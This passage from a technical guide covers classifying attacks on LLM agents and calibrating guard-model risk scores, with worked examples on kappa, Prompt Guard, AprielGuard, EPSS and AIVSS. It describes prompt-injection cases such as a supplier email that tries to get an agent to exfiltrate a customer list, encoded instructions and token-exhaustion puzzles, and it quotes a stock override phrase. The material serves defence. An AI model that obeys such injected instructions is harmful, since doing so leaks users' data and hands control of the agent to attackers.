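| System and tool hijacking (elevation of privilege) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Information exfiltration (information disclosure) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Service disruption (denial of service) | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

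An attack's target is safety bypass (the first row) if the attack succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and system hijacking (the second row) if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool or running code. A model that writes malware on request falls under the first row, and an agent that runs it falls under the second. The distinction is useful because harmful text calls for content filters, while harmful actions call for access controls and sandboxes. A scheme with a single malware class can keep this distinction by recording whether the agent wrote the program or ran it.

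The matrix also shows how little the public benchmarks test. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and methods for getting models to answer them, covers four cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injection against agents, cover hijacking and exfiltration in the indirect injection column. The three benchmarks together cover six of 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks added none. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so Iyer and colleagues' description of the three main benchmarks as having no cells in common is true only between HarmBench and the other two.

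The six cells that benchmarks cover hold about 80% of the matrix's leaves. Iyer and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them the ones that matter, because leaf counts measure how much researchers have studied a threat, not how dangerous it is. No benchmark covers service disruption, yet one published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, so a test that checks only answers would miss it.

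The matrix has no leaves in the cell for exfiltration by indirect injection, although two benchmarks test this attack and the supplier's email is a clear example of it. This is probably because the scheme gives each leaf only one target. Many of the injection leaves are named after a route, such as a calendar invitation, which an attacker can use for any goal, and 45 of the 49 were placed under hijacking. Damianakis and Psounis object that Iyer and colleagues put the delivery route on the same axis as the technique. An encoded instruction in an email is obfuscation by technique and indirect injection by route, so it belongs in two columns. A third axis for the route would solve both problems.

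Dropping spoofing is also questionable for agents that act on someone's behalf. An email with false bank details works because the sender pretends to be a supplier, and this attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four rows.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

A well-organized scheme may still fail when two people try to use it. The simplest check is to have both label the same items and count how often they agree, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If exfiltration is rare, two people who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

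Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each decide whether 100 items are exfiltration.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 items, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.85$. Ana says yes to 30% of items and Ben to 25%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of items and no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.60$. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually fill:

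$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the class is. Suppose Ana and Ben label another 100 items and again disagree on 15, in the same pattern, but both say yes to only 2 and both say no to 83. They still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement is now about 83% and kappa falls to 0.13. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which items are exfiltration. Of the items that at least one reviewer called exfiltration, both did so for 20 of 35 in the first sample and for 2 of 17 in the second. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so a team that labels a random sample will mostly learn how well its reviewers recognise ordinary email. It should add suspected attacks of each class to the sample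 and publish the full table next to kappa.

Kappa also can't show that the labels are right, because two reviewers who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly. Onitiju and Vakilinia report a high kappa of 0.89 for their six categories, but they did the labelling themselves, and people who design a scheme know rules that they never wrote down.

### Where labellers disagreed

Iyer and colleagues tested their scheme by having two experts independently label 115 attacks and having Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already classified.

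| Level | Classes | Experts' agreement | Experts' kappa | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target row | 4 | not reported | not reported | 94.5% |
| Matrix cell | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 | 80.5% |
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 | 63.0% |

At leaf level, kappa is nearly the same as raw agreement because two people choosing among 507 leaves almost never match by luck.

Agreement in this table is higher for coarser classes partly because of arithmetic. Two labellers who agree on a leaf automatically agree on its cell and its row, so merging classes can never lower raw agreement. A scheme with one class would score 100% and be useless, so higher agreement alone doesn't make coarse classes better. The figures are more useful for deciding which level a given report can rely on. A monthly count by target would be fairly reliable, but a ranking of individual leaves would partly reflect who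 did the labelling.

The experts disagreed on 34 leaves. In 29 of those cases, one expert accepted the leaf the model had suggested and the other wanted a more specific one in the same branch. This is a difference in habits, and the rule "choose the most specific leaf that fits" would remove much of it. Because the experts were reviewing the model's suggestions, they may have agreed more often than they would have with a blank form.

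In sixteen disagreements, the experts put the sample in different cells. In nine of these, they agreed on the target but not the technique, for example on whether an attempt to extract a prompt was instructional or obfuscated. In the other seven, they disagreed about the target. One expert classed the extraction of documents from an agent's search system as hijacking and the other as exfiltration, the same overlap as in the supplier's email. Information disclosure was the hardest to agree on, with cross-cell disagreements on 6 of 15 samples. That is a small sample, but anyone planning an exfiltration class should expect to spend time defining its boundaries.

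The two models had similar difficulties. Of their 39 cross-cell disagreements, 28 were only about technique, most often persuasion versus obfuscation. The other 11 involved the target, and six of those concerned the boundary that the output-versus-execution rule is supposed to settle.

### From a first draft to a versioned scheme

Labelling starts with written rules. Damianakis and Psounis give each class a test that a labeller can apply to the text alone, and they fix the order of the tests. Labellers decode any hidden text first, because the other tests need the decoded instruction. Short rules cover hard cases that recur. For example, a claim of authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, but the same claim in a fake system tag counts as structural spoofing. (They use "social engineering" to mean pressure on the model, which is another reason to publish definitions with the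 names.) They also require a supporting quotation from the item for every label, so that a reviewer can check the decision quickly.

Next, at least two people who did not write the rules should label the same sample without consulting each other. They need the same information the guard model gets, or they will be doing a different task. If they agree on 86% of 115 items, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 15 items, the margin is so wide that only large problems show up.

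Teams should publish the agreement score from before raters discuss their labels, because it is the better guide to what a new reviewer would achieve with the original instructions. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of web attacks, pairs of raters began with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of between 0.22 and 0.41 on one overall score. After calibrating with each other, they reached 0.93 to 0.97. Calibration is worth doing, and a check by a fourth expert suggests that the raters had learned more than each other's habits. If discussion produces new rules, the team should test them on fresh items.

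Independent labels need a different measure, since two reviewers may agree on one label and differ on another. Damianakis and Psounis use micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra labels. Their labelling model scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques against the labels one author gave 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The class score is somewhat inflated because one class, instruction manipulation, appears in 99% of the benchmark templates and accounts for about half of all their class labels, so anyone who always ticks it starts with a good score. Reporting kappa separately for each class would avoid this.

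The team should then list the pairs of classes that labellers confuse most and read the items. The remedy depends on the cause:

- If the rule is ambiguous, rewrite it and add the item as an example.
- If the labellers lacked evidence, such as the user's original request, show them more of the run.
- If both labels are correct, allow both.
- If the labels are hard to tell apart and lead to the same response, merge them.

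It is better to merge two classes because labelers confuse them than because they often occur together. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined the categories of nine safety datasets into 19, then cut these to 15 by merging ones that frequently appear together, such as hate speech and discrimination. That may be fine for moderating content, but for agents the same rule could merge injection with exfiltration, because injection is often the means of exfiltration. The operator would then no longer know from the label whether to clean up a web page or report a data leak.

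Splitting classes also needs strict criteria. Iyer and colleagues found 60 leaves that each contained ten or more different techniques. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contained 126, and they recommend dividing it by method. Damianakis and Psounis would add a new top-level class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, cannot be a technique within an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources, and has its own defence. The last two conditions suit any scheme because they exclude classes that are merely new or that nobody would treat differently.

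Every change to the scheme needs a version number. A team can raise the minor number (1.4 to 1.5) for clearer wording that moves no items between classes, and the major number (1.5 to 2.0) for a merge, a split or a moved boundary. At each major change, the team should label a few hundred items under both versions and keep a table of how the old labels map to the new ones. Analysts can then estimate how much of a sudden rise in exfiltration comes from the new definition.

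### Prompt Guard goes from three labels to two

Meta gave the first Prompt Guard two attack labels, jailbreak and injection, so that developers could filter user messages and outside data differently. Users should have some freedom in how they talk to an application, so developers would filter their messages only for jailbreaks. Nobody expects a web page to give a language model commands, so developers would filter outside data for both. The injection label therefore covered any instruction that seemed out of place, even a polite request to recommend one product over its rivals.

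Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* says the earlier injection label, which was meant to detect prompts that might cause unintentional instruction-following, proved "too broad to be useful" in practice. The new models focus on explicit, known attack patterns. Meta's developer documentation, *prompt guard*, describes the change only as a simplification.

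The breadth problem is plausible because a classifier that reads only the text can't determine which instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

Meta also changed the definition when it merged the two labels. An item now counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to work. The product recommendation met the old definition of injection but does not meet the new definition of malicious. The same is true of the supplier's email if it just asks for the customer list without telling the agent to disregard anything. The model may still flag such text, but the new definition doesn't cover it. If an operator sees fewer alerts after upgrading, the cause could be fewer false alarms or attacks that the new definition excludes.

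Prompt Guard also shows why a log needs class names and versions. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, says that the model files identify the classes only as LABEL_0 and LABEL_1. In the first version's sample code, position 1 is injection and position 2 is jailbreak, but in the second version position 1 is malicious. If a log stored only the number, a 1 would mean something different after the upgrade, and no software would report an error.

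### AprielGuard keeps the detail out of the verdict

By contrast, *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed list of attacks on agents, along with a guard model built at the software company ServiceNow. The list has five broad groups, covering tools, planning, memory, cooperation between agents, and resources. These groups are divided into 17 mechanisms and dozens of named attacks, such as a fake update to a tool's description or a forged message from a trusted agent.

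AprielGuard classifies each item twice, independently, once for unsafe content and once for adversarial behaviour. A plain request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but not adversarial, while the same request wrapped in a jailbreak persona is both. For unsafe content the model also lists the categories, but for attacks it returns only "adversarial" or "non-adversarial". The team used finer categories to annotate its benchmark of agent runs, so that testers can see which kinds of attack and which stages of a run the examples cover. It compared guard models only on binary verdicts because their categories are too different to match up.

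It makes sense to use detailed categories in a test plan and fewer in a verdict. If a test plan omits a category, nobody tests that attack, but every extra category in a verdict is another chance to be wrong. However, an operator who receives only the label "adversarial" still has to find out whether to look for stolen data or a poisoned memory. Five independent labels are a reasonable compromise.

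The list also shows how hard it is to keep fine-grained categories distinct. One attack, exploiting the limit on tokens, appears under both unintended execution and resource exhaustion. "Encoded jailbreak" and "encoded jailbreaks" are separate entries under the same mechanism.

Even the binary label, adversarial or non-adversarial, is not clearly defined. Kasundra and colleagues give a message that tells the model to disregard everything above and say hello as an example of safe but adversarial content. Yet they instructed the model that wrote explanations for the training data to treat a manipulative request as non-adversarial if what it asks for is harmless. A labeller following the example and one following the instructions would disagree on every such message, and merging classes would not fix this. The scheme needs a sentence stating whether a harmless override counts as adversarial.

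### When a scheme needs "other" and "unknown"

Five classes can't cover every attack, so an attack that fits none of them is labeled "other". For example, a web page might contain a pointless puzzle that makes a reasoning model run up a large bill. If the page contains no instruction or request for data, it passes none of the five tests, but it is still an attack because someone designed it to do damage.

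"Unknown" means that there is too little evidence to choose a class. This can happen with the misaddressed payroll file when a guard model screens only the action. The risk score can still be high. Unlike "other", an "unknown" label should be temporary, because a reviewer with access to the whole run can usually replace it. Harmless items are labeled "none", and an empty field is appropriate when the guard model crashed or returned unreadable output.

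Forcing a choice is acceptable when every item is known to belong to one of the classes, as in a sorted collection of past incidents. In live traffic, it puts items that fit no class into the nearest one. Iyer and colleagues let their classifier mark an item as not an attack, or as an attack that fitted no leaf. It left 161 of the 2,521 supposed attacks without a leaf. On review, many turned out to be umbrella terms, training-time methods or evaluation tools, and the team found no new type of attack among them. Even with both options available, the classifier put non-attacks into a leaf in 2 of the 200 cases that experts checked.

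Someone should be responsible for the "other" class, or it becomes a place to put difficult items. That person should regularly check it for groups of items that share a mechanism and a remedy, since these are candidates for a new class. If reviewers keep moving items from "other" into existing classes, the definitions are too hard to apply. When "unknown" grows, the guard model probably needs to see more of the run, and new classes would not help.

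## Deciding what the risk score measures

The verdict on the supplier's email has a risk score of 0.93, meaning a 93% probability that the email is an attack. Other products use "risk" for the chance that an attack succeeds, the damage it would do, or the expected loss. Some report the model's confidence in its own label, which looks the same on a dashboard. These numbers can differ widely for the same email, and checking each one requires different data.

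### Five numbers for one email

Suppose the company has tested similar emails on a copy of its agent, and the copy obeyed one in five. The company estimates that losing the customer list would cost €200,000. All the values below are invented.

| Quantity | Supplier's email | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the item is an attack | 0.93 | the email and its context |
| Probability that the attack succeeds | 0.20 | the agent's model and its other defences |
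| Severity if it succeeds | €200,000 | the data and tools the agent can use |
| Expected loss | €37,200 | any of the above |
| Confidence in the chosen label | 0.93 for "attack" | the label that the guard model chose |

CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare, defines risk as likelihood times impact. By that definition, only the expected loss is a risk. The likelihood has to be the chance of the loss itself, which here is the chance of an attempt times the chance that it works, or 0.93 × 0.20. Multiplying €200,000 by 0.93 alone would give €186,000, which assumes that every attempt works.

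Confidence in the label equals the risk score here only because the guard model chose "attack". If it labels a newsletter "safe" with a confidence of 0.97, the newsletter's risk score is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03. An operator who sorted by confidence would review the newsletter before the supplier's email. With more than two labels, confidence in the chosen label may not be enough to calculate the risk score. In the earlier softmax example, the classifier's confidence in "prompt injection" was 0.47, but the chance of some kind of attack was 0.94.

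The best risk score for a guard model is the probability that an item is an attack, mainly because people can check it. A reviewer can read an email afterwards and decide whether it fits a threat class. Whether an attack would succeed is much harder to check, because nobody sees what a blocked email would have done. A team would have to replay blocked emails on a copy of the agent, and repeat this whenever the agent's model changed.

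An expected loss can't replace the probability in the log. A figure of €37,200 could come from the near-certain theft of something relatively cheap or from a remote chance of a ruinous loss, and nobody can tell which from the product alone. An operator could fairly object that a clumsy attack with no chance of working hardly deserves an alert, and that the money at stake is what matters in the end. These are reasons to estimate success and loss separately and to use both estimates when choosing an action.

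### Event, unit and time horizon

To calibrate a probability, you need to know which event it refers to, what unit it applies to and what period it covers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which scores published software vulnerabilities, specifies all three. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* quotes the maintainers' definition, in which the unit is one vulnerability, the event is observed exploitation activity, and the period is the 30 days after each daily score.

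*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the EPSS group collects evidence of exploitation from networks of sensors, most of which detect known attack patterns. The event EPSS predicts therefore includes failed attempts and excludes successful attacks that no sensor detected. The first model predicted exploitation within a year of a vulnerability's publication, but practitioners mostly decide what to patch in the next cycle, so version 2 shortened the horizon to 30 days.

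A change of horizon can transform a score. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, wanted annual probabilities for a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. They converted the 30-day scores with the formula

$$P_{365} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{365/30}$$

which turns a 5% chance per month into 46% per year. They call this naive because it assumes that the score stays constant. It also treats each month as a fresh draw. If attackers hit the same 5% of vulnerabilities every month and ignored the rest, the annual figure would still be 5%. The sensor data suggest at least some repetition: Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million daily records of exploitation for only 12,243 vulnerabilities, an average of more than 500 days each.

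Once the definition is fixed, anyone can test the scores. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) grouped vulnerabilities by predicted probability and compared each group's prediction with the share that attackers had exploited. The two matched fairly well for the first model. Version 5, due for release on 15 June 2026, refines the calibration, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The 23% improvement in that announcement is in how well the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the others, not in calibration.

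A guard model could score a paragraph, an email or a whole run. If an agent reads 40 emails in a run and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an attack, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. A score of 0.01 for each email and a score of 0.33 for the run can both be right, but they need different thresholds.

The supplier's email either is or isn't an attack when it arrives, so a score for the chance that it is an attack needs no forecast period. The score does need a fixed deadline for labeling the email, because investigators may learn a week later that somebody had taken over the supplier's account. Without a deadline, last week's emails will look safer than last month's just because investigators have had less time. A score for the chance that an attack succeeds would need a forecast period, because an instruction that the agent saves to its memory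 may take effect weeks later.

### Six scales in use

The scores that operators encounter are less similar than they look. Cloudflare, a web-security company, provides *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* as a field that customers can use in firewall rules. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) is a standard format for exchanging threat reports. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual severity scale for software flaws, and *Vulnerability Metrics* explains how the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applies it. OWASP's AIVSS, now at version 0.8, extends CVSS to agents.

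| Scale | What it measures | Range | A high value means | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | likelihood that a prompt is an injection | 1 to 99 | probably harmless | 100 if there is no score |
| any-guardrail | risk, as each guard model measures it | 0 to 1 | riskier | empty field |
| EPSS | probability of observed exploitation within 30 days | 0 to 1 | exploitation more likely | no entry |
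| STIX confidence | the author's confidence in the data | 0 to 100 | more confident | property left out |
| CVSS, as NVD applies it | severity of a software flaw | 0 to 10 | more severe | worst case |
| AIVSS | severity of a weakness in an agent | 0 to 10 | more severe | cautious default values |

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes scores of 1 to 19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 as moderate and 50 to 99 as low. It suggests blocking below 20, 30 or 50, depending on how many false alarms the operator can accept. Because lower scores mean higher risk, raising the threshold catches more attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means riskier, raising it catches fewer, so an administrator who is used to one scale and adjusts the other by habit will move the threshold in the wrong direction.

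A developer could convert Cloudflare's scores to the usual scale, where higher means riskier, by computing $1 - s/100$, so that 7 becomes 0.93. The result still isn't a probability of attack. Cloudflare describes its riskiest band by how strongly a prompt resembles known injections, and its documentation of the scale gives no attack rate for any score.

Cloudflare justifies using a score instead of a yes or no by describing prompt injection as a spectrum, since a creative writing request may resemble an attack without being one. Under the definitions used here, such a request is not an attack, so the score can only express the guard model's uncertainty about whether a request is an attack.

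Direction errors can also happen in code. Guard functions in Pydantic treat true as "allow", and Python counts any non-empty string as true, so returning the label "unsafe" lets an item through. Python also counts every number except zero as true, so a developer who returned the risk score itself would let the supplier's email through at 0.93 and block only items that score exactly 0.

### Ranks and levels that look like probabilities

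GitHub (2024) shows two EPSS figures for each vulnerability: the probability of exploitation and the percentile, which is the share of other vulnerabilities with a lower probability. In the 2019 EPSS model, a vulnerability at the 75th percentile had only a 1.9% chance of exploitation. IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin system in the comparison by Hellsten and colleagues, scores vulnerabilities from 1 to 10. A score of 7.0 means that active exploitation is more likely than for 70% of vulnerabilities, not that it has a 70% chance of happening. A guard model that reported percentiles would give some emails a score of 0.99 even in a month without attacks.

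When an event is rare, a calibrated model gives most cases a low probability, and many of the events come from that large group. In the 2019 EPSS model, the median score of exploited vulnerabilities was 5.7%. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study by Koscinski and colleagues in which only 19.9% of the vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS. This shows that EPSS can't single out most of them in advance, but it doesn't show that EPSS is badly calibrated.

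A score between 0 and 1 may also be a confidence level converted to a number. The guard library any-guardrail puts grades and scores from many guard models on one scale where higher is riskier. *Lakera Guard Guardrail Usage*, a page in its documentation, covers a commercial guard that reports confidence as levels. The library converts these to numbers, from 1.0 for "confident" to 0.2 for "unlikely", and uses the highest number among the detected threats. A score of 0.2 therefore means "unlikely", and there is no reason to expect a fifth of the items with that score to be attacks. The guard also looks for personal data and profanity, so an operator should check which detector produced a 1.0 before treating it as an attack.

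STIX confidence measures how confident authors are that their data is correct. An analyst could report with a confidence of 97 that the supplier's email is harmless, and software that imported the 97 as a risk score would raise an alarm. Translating the numbers into words also causes confusion, because OASIS prescribes several conversion tables. A confidence of 35 is "Med" on one scale and "Unlikely" on another.

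### When there is no score

Cloudflare uses 100 for requests that it did not score. A rule that blocks scores below 20 will never block such a request, so a failure in scoring doesn't stop legitimate traffic. But the formula $1 - s/100$ turns 100 into a risk of 0, and any average that includes these requests will understate the risk. Software has to check for 100 before converting or averaging scores.

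In OASIS's *MISP Taxonomies* (2016), a mailing-list discussion, Jason Keirstead of IBM suggested that STIX reserve −1 for "unknown" confidence. The published standard instead omits the property when confidence is unspecified and uses 0 for no confidence at all. This is safer because a missing property can't accidentally be included in an average or satisfy a "less than" rule.

If a vendor announces a flaw without giving any details, NVD assumes the worst case and rates it 10.0. That is a defensible precaution for severity, but readers who see only the number can't tell a flaw known to be critical from an undocumented one. A guard model that did the same would give its highest risk score to every item it failed to read, which would make calibration impossible.

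When there is no score, an empty field is the best option, provided that nobody reads it as safe. Hellsten and colleagues report that more than 22% of the exploited vulnerabilities in Koscinski and colleagues' study had no EPSS score before attackers used them. The log should also record why a score is missing, because a model that returns only a verdict, such as the one in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, never has a score, whereas a missing score from another model may mean that it crashed.

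### Severity scales rate weaknesses

NVD warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw may never attract an attacker. Tan and colleagues found no clear correlation between CVSS severity and EPSS likelihood of exploitation in a sample of about 132,000 vulnerabilities.

AIVSS starts from the CVSS score of a weakness and increases it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

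$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{uplift}) \times M$$

$F$ is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, tool access and memory. $T$ is between 0.5 and 1 and depends on whether anyone has exploited the weakness. $M$ is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. By default, OWASP assumes that a working exploit exists ($T = 0.97$) and that mitigation is weak.

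In the supplier case, the weakness is that the agent obeys instructions in emails. Suppose its CVSS score is 6.0 and the ten ratings add up to 4.5. The uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.75, which gives an AIVSS score of 7.7, or "High". Strong mitigation would reduce this to 5.2, or "Medium". The score would be the same before the supplier's email arrived, or when the agent read a newsletter. AIVSS can help a company decide whether to let the agent send email at all, but a guard model can't use it to decide which email to block.

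The formula multiplies the whole score by $M$, which is 0.67 for a weakness with strong mitigation. Such a weakness can't score above 6.7, so it can never be rated "High", however much damage it could do. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional.

OWASP also tells users not to average AIVSS scores, because a one-point step doesn't represent the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale. For the same reason, multiplying 0.93 by 7.7 doesn't give an expected loss. To calculate an expected loss, users need to measure losses in money or another unit that can be added up.

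Other severity ratings apply to whole kinds of attack. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) rates fifty kinds for the education sector by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and classes direct injection as critical. A university could use these ratings to set priorities, but every direct injection would get the same rating, however doubtful the evidence in a particular message. The verdict therefore needs a field for severity, separate from the risk score. The any-guardrail result format in *Types* has a severity field for each category, next to the category's score.

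### How a certain injection can score 35

Some products combine several findings into one number. TalonAI's *Risk Scoring* describes a score from 0 to 100 with weights of 35% for prompt injection, 30% for jailbreak, 20% for exposed personal data and 15% for breaches of the customer's own policies. Its sample code blocks requests above 70 and logs those above 30 for review. The documentation lists the weights but no formula, so the following calculation is a design example, and the product may work differently. The simplest reading is a weighted sum of four probabilities:

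$$S = 35\,p_{\text{injection}} + 30\,p_{\text{jailbreak}} + 20\,p_{\text{personal data}} + 15\,p_{\text{policy}}$$

An item that is certainly an injection and nothing else scores 35, so the sample code logs it and lets it through. If it is certainly a jailbreak as well, it scores 65 and still passes. An injection that also exposes personal data and breaches a policy scores exactly 70, but the code blocks only scores above 70. Under this formula, the code could never block an item that shows no sign of a jailbreak, and the supplier's email shows hardly any.

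Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a harmless payroll form that contains personal data and matches a policy also scores 35, the same as an injection that is certain. The weights may reasonably reflect how much each finding matters, but adding them up lets the absence of one problem offset the presence of another.

A composite score, such as a weighted sum, may be good enough for deciding what to look at first. Hellsten and colleagues found that four vulnerability scoring systems disagreed strongly, and suggest that a composite might set priorities better than any one of them. Combining many signals is not a problem in itself. Version 3 of EPSS uses 1,477 variables, but Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on records of the event it predicts, so the data determine how much each variable counts.

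A designer who has only separate detector outputs can combine the attack classes into one score and report personal data and policy breaches in separate fields. The table compares the weighted sum with two other rules. The first takes the highest attack probability. The second computes the probability that at least one attack is present, $1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$, assuming the two attacks are independent. CVSS uses the same form of formula to combine its three kinds of impact.

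| Item | Injection | Jailbreak | Weighted sum | Highest | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain injection | 1.00 | 0.00 | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Supplier's email | 0.93 | 0.05 | 34 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unclear message | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Payroll form | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both alternatives handle the clear cases well. For the unclear message, the correct score depends on how the classes overlap. It is 0.50 if every such injection is also a jailbreak, and 1.00 if every such message is exactly one of the two. A better approach is to train a separate output for "any attack" and check it directly.

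### A specification for the score

Rounding also needs a rule, because it can change a decision. A score of 0.804 is above a threshold of 0.80 until it is rounded to two decimals. Rounding also removes differences between low scores, and most scores are low if attacks are rare. In the 2019 EPSS model, 76% of predictions were 2% or less, so rounding to two decimals would have reduced them to 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02.

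The following specification would suit the office agent.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | The item contains an attack in at least one of the five classes or "other", under class scheme 1.4, whether or not the attack would succeed |
| Unit | One tool output, such as a whole email with the text of its attachments |
| Evidence | The item, its source and the user's request |
| Label deadline | Reviewers settle the label within 30 days of screening |
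| Range and direction | 0 to 1, higher is riskier |
| Meaning | Of the items with scores near 0.8, about 80% are attacks |
| Excluded | Severity, expected loss and confidence in the label, which have their own fields |
| Missing score | Empty field plus a reason, such as "not screened", "timed out" or "model gives no score"; never 0, 1 or a code number |
| Rounding | Store the score as the model returns it, compare it with the threshold, and round half up to two decimals only for display |
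| Extremes on display | Show "under 0.01" and "over 0.99" instead of 0.00 and 1.00 |

If the team changes the event, the unit, the evidence or the label deadline, old and new scores are no longer comparable. The team then has to give the specification a new version number and check the calibration again.

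## Obtaining a score from a model and calibrating it

The specification for the office agent requires that about 80% of items scored near 0.8 be attacks. Guard models rarely produce scores that meet this requirement on their own. A team has to get scores from the model, compare them with what reviewers found, and usually correct them.

### Three sources of a score

The simplest risk score is a classifier's softmax or sigmoid output, calculated from its raw scores (logits). This output looks like a probability but is often too extreme, because a classifier that already classifies its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

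A prompted language model has no output layer for attacks, but it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, a developer can read the logits $z$ of the two label words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, scored guard models this way:

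$$p(\text{attack}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{attack}}}}{e^{z_{\text{attack}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With logits of 6.1 for "attack" and 3.2 for "safe", the score is 0.95. The score does not show how likely the model was to write either word. If "attack" had a probability of 1.9% and "safe" had 0.1%, the score would still be 0.95, even though the model had a 98% chance of writing something else, such as a refusal. The sum of the two probabilities is therefore worth logging too. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Reasoning's Razor* by ending the prompt partway through a line of structured output, where only a label can follow.

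Some guard models write out their reasoning before the label, which tends to make the label more accurate but the score less useful. Chegini and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to "unsafe" for one harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, their fine-tuned safety classifier had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of another reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold.

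The labels can also be grades. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) has a model grade the harmfulness of a response from 1 to 5, then weights each grade by its token probability and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

An average score is finer than a single grade, but an average of 3 can mean moderate harm or an even split between grades of 1 and 5. Either way, it measures severity, so it belongs in the severity field.

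The third source is a number that the model writes, for example when asked for a risk score from 0 to 100. Getting this number requires no access to the model's internals, but written numbers are coarse and often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly choose from a few round ones, and that a scale from 0 to 20 works better. Both papers studied confidence in general, not the risk of an attack.

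Chegini and colleagues compared written numbers with token probabilities on nine safety datasets, using the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the average recall at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written number, 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the written numbers gave a recall of zero on five of the nine datasets. Yet the two methods ranked items similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Tied scores probably explain the difference in recall. Suppose a model writes 100 for 30 of 1,000 harmless items. Even the highest threshold then flags 3% of them, so the only way to keep the FPR below 1% is to flag nothing, which makes recall zero.

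### When the provider hides token probabilities

Many operators have to use the score a model writes in its response because their provider doesn't return token probabilities. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude API has no setting for returning them and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

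The simplest remedy is to treat each number the model writes as a category. If the model writes 18 on a scale from 0 to 20 for 100 emails, and reviewers find that 70 of them are attacks, the log should show 0.70 for the next email that gets an 18. This requires enough reviewed emails for each number, which is another reason to prefer a short scale.

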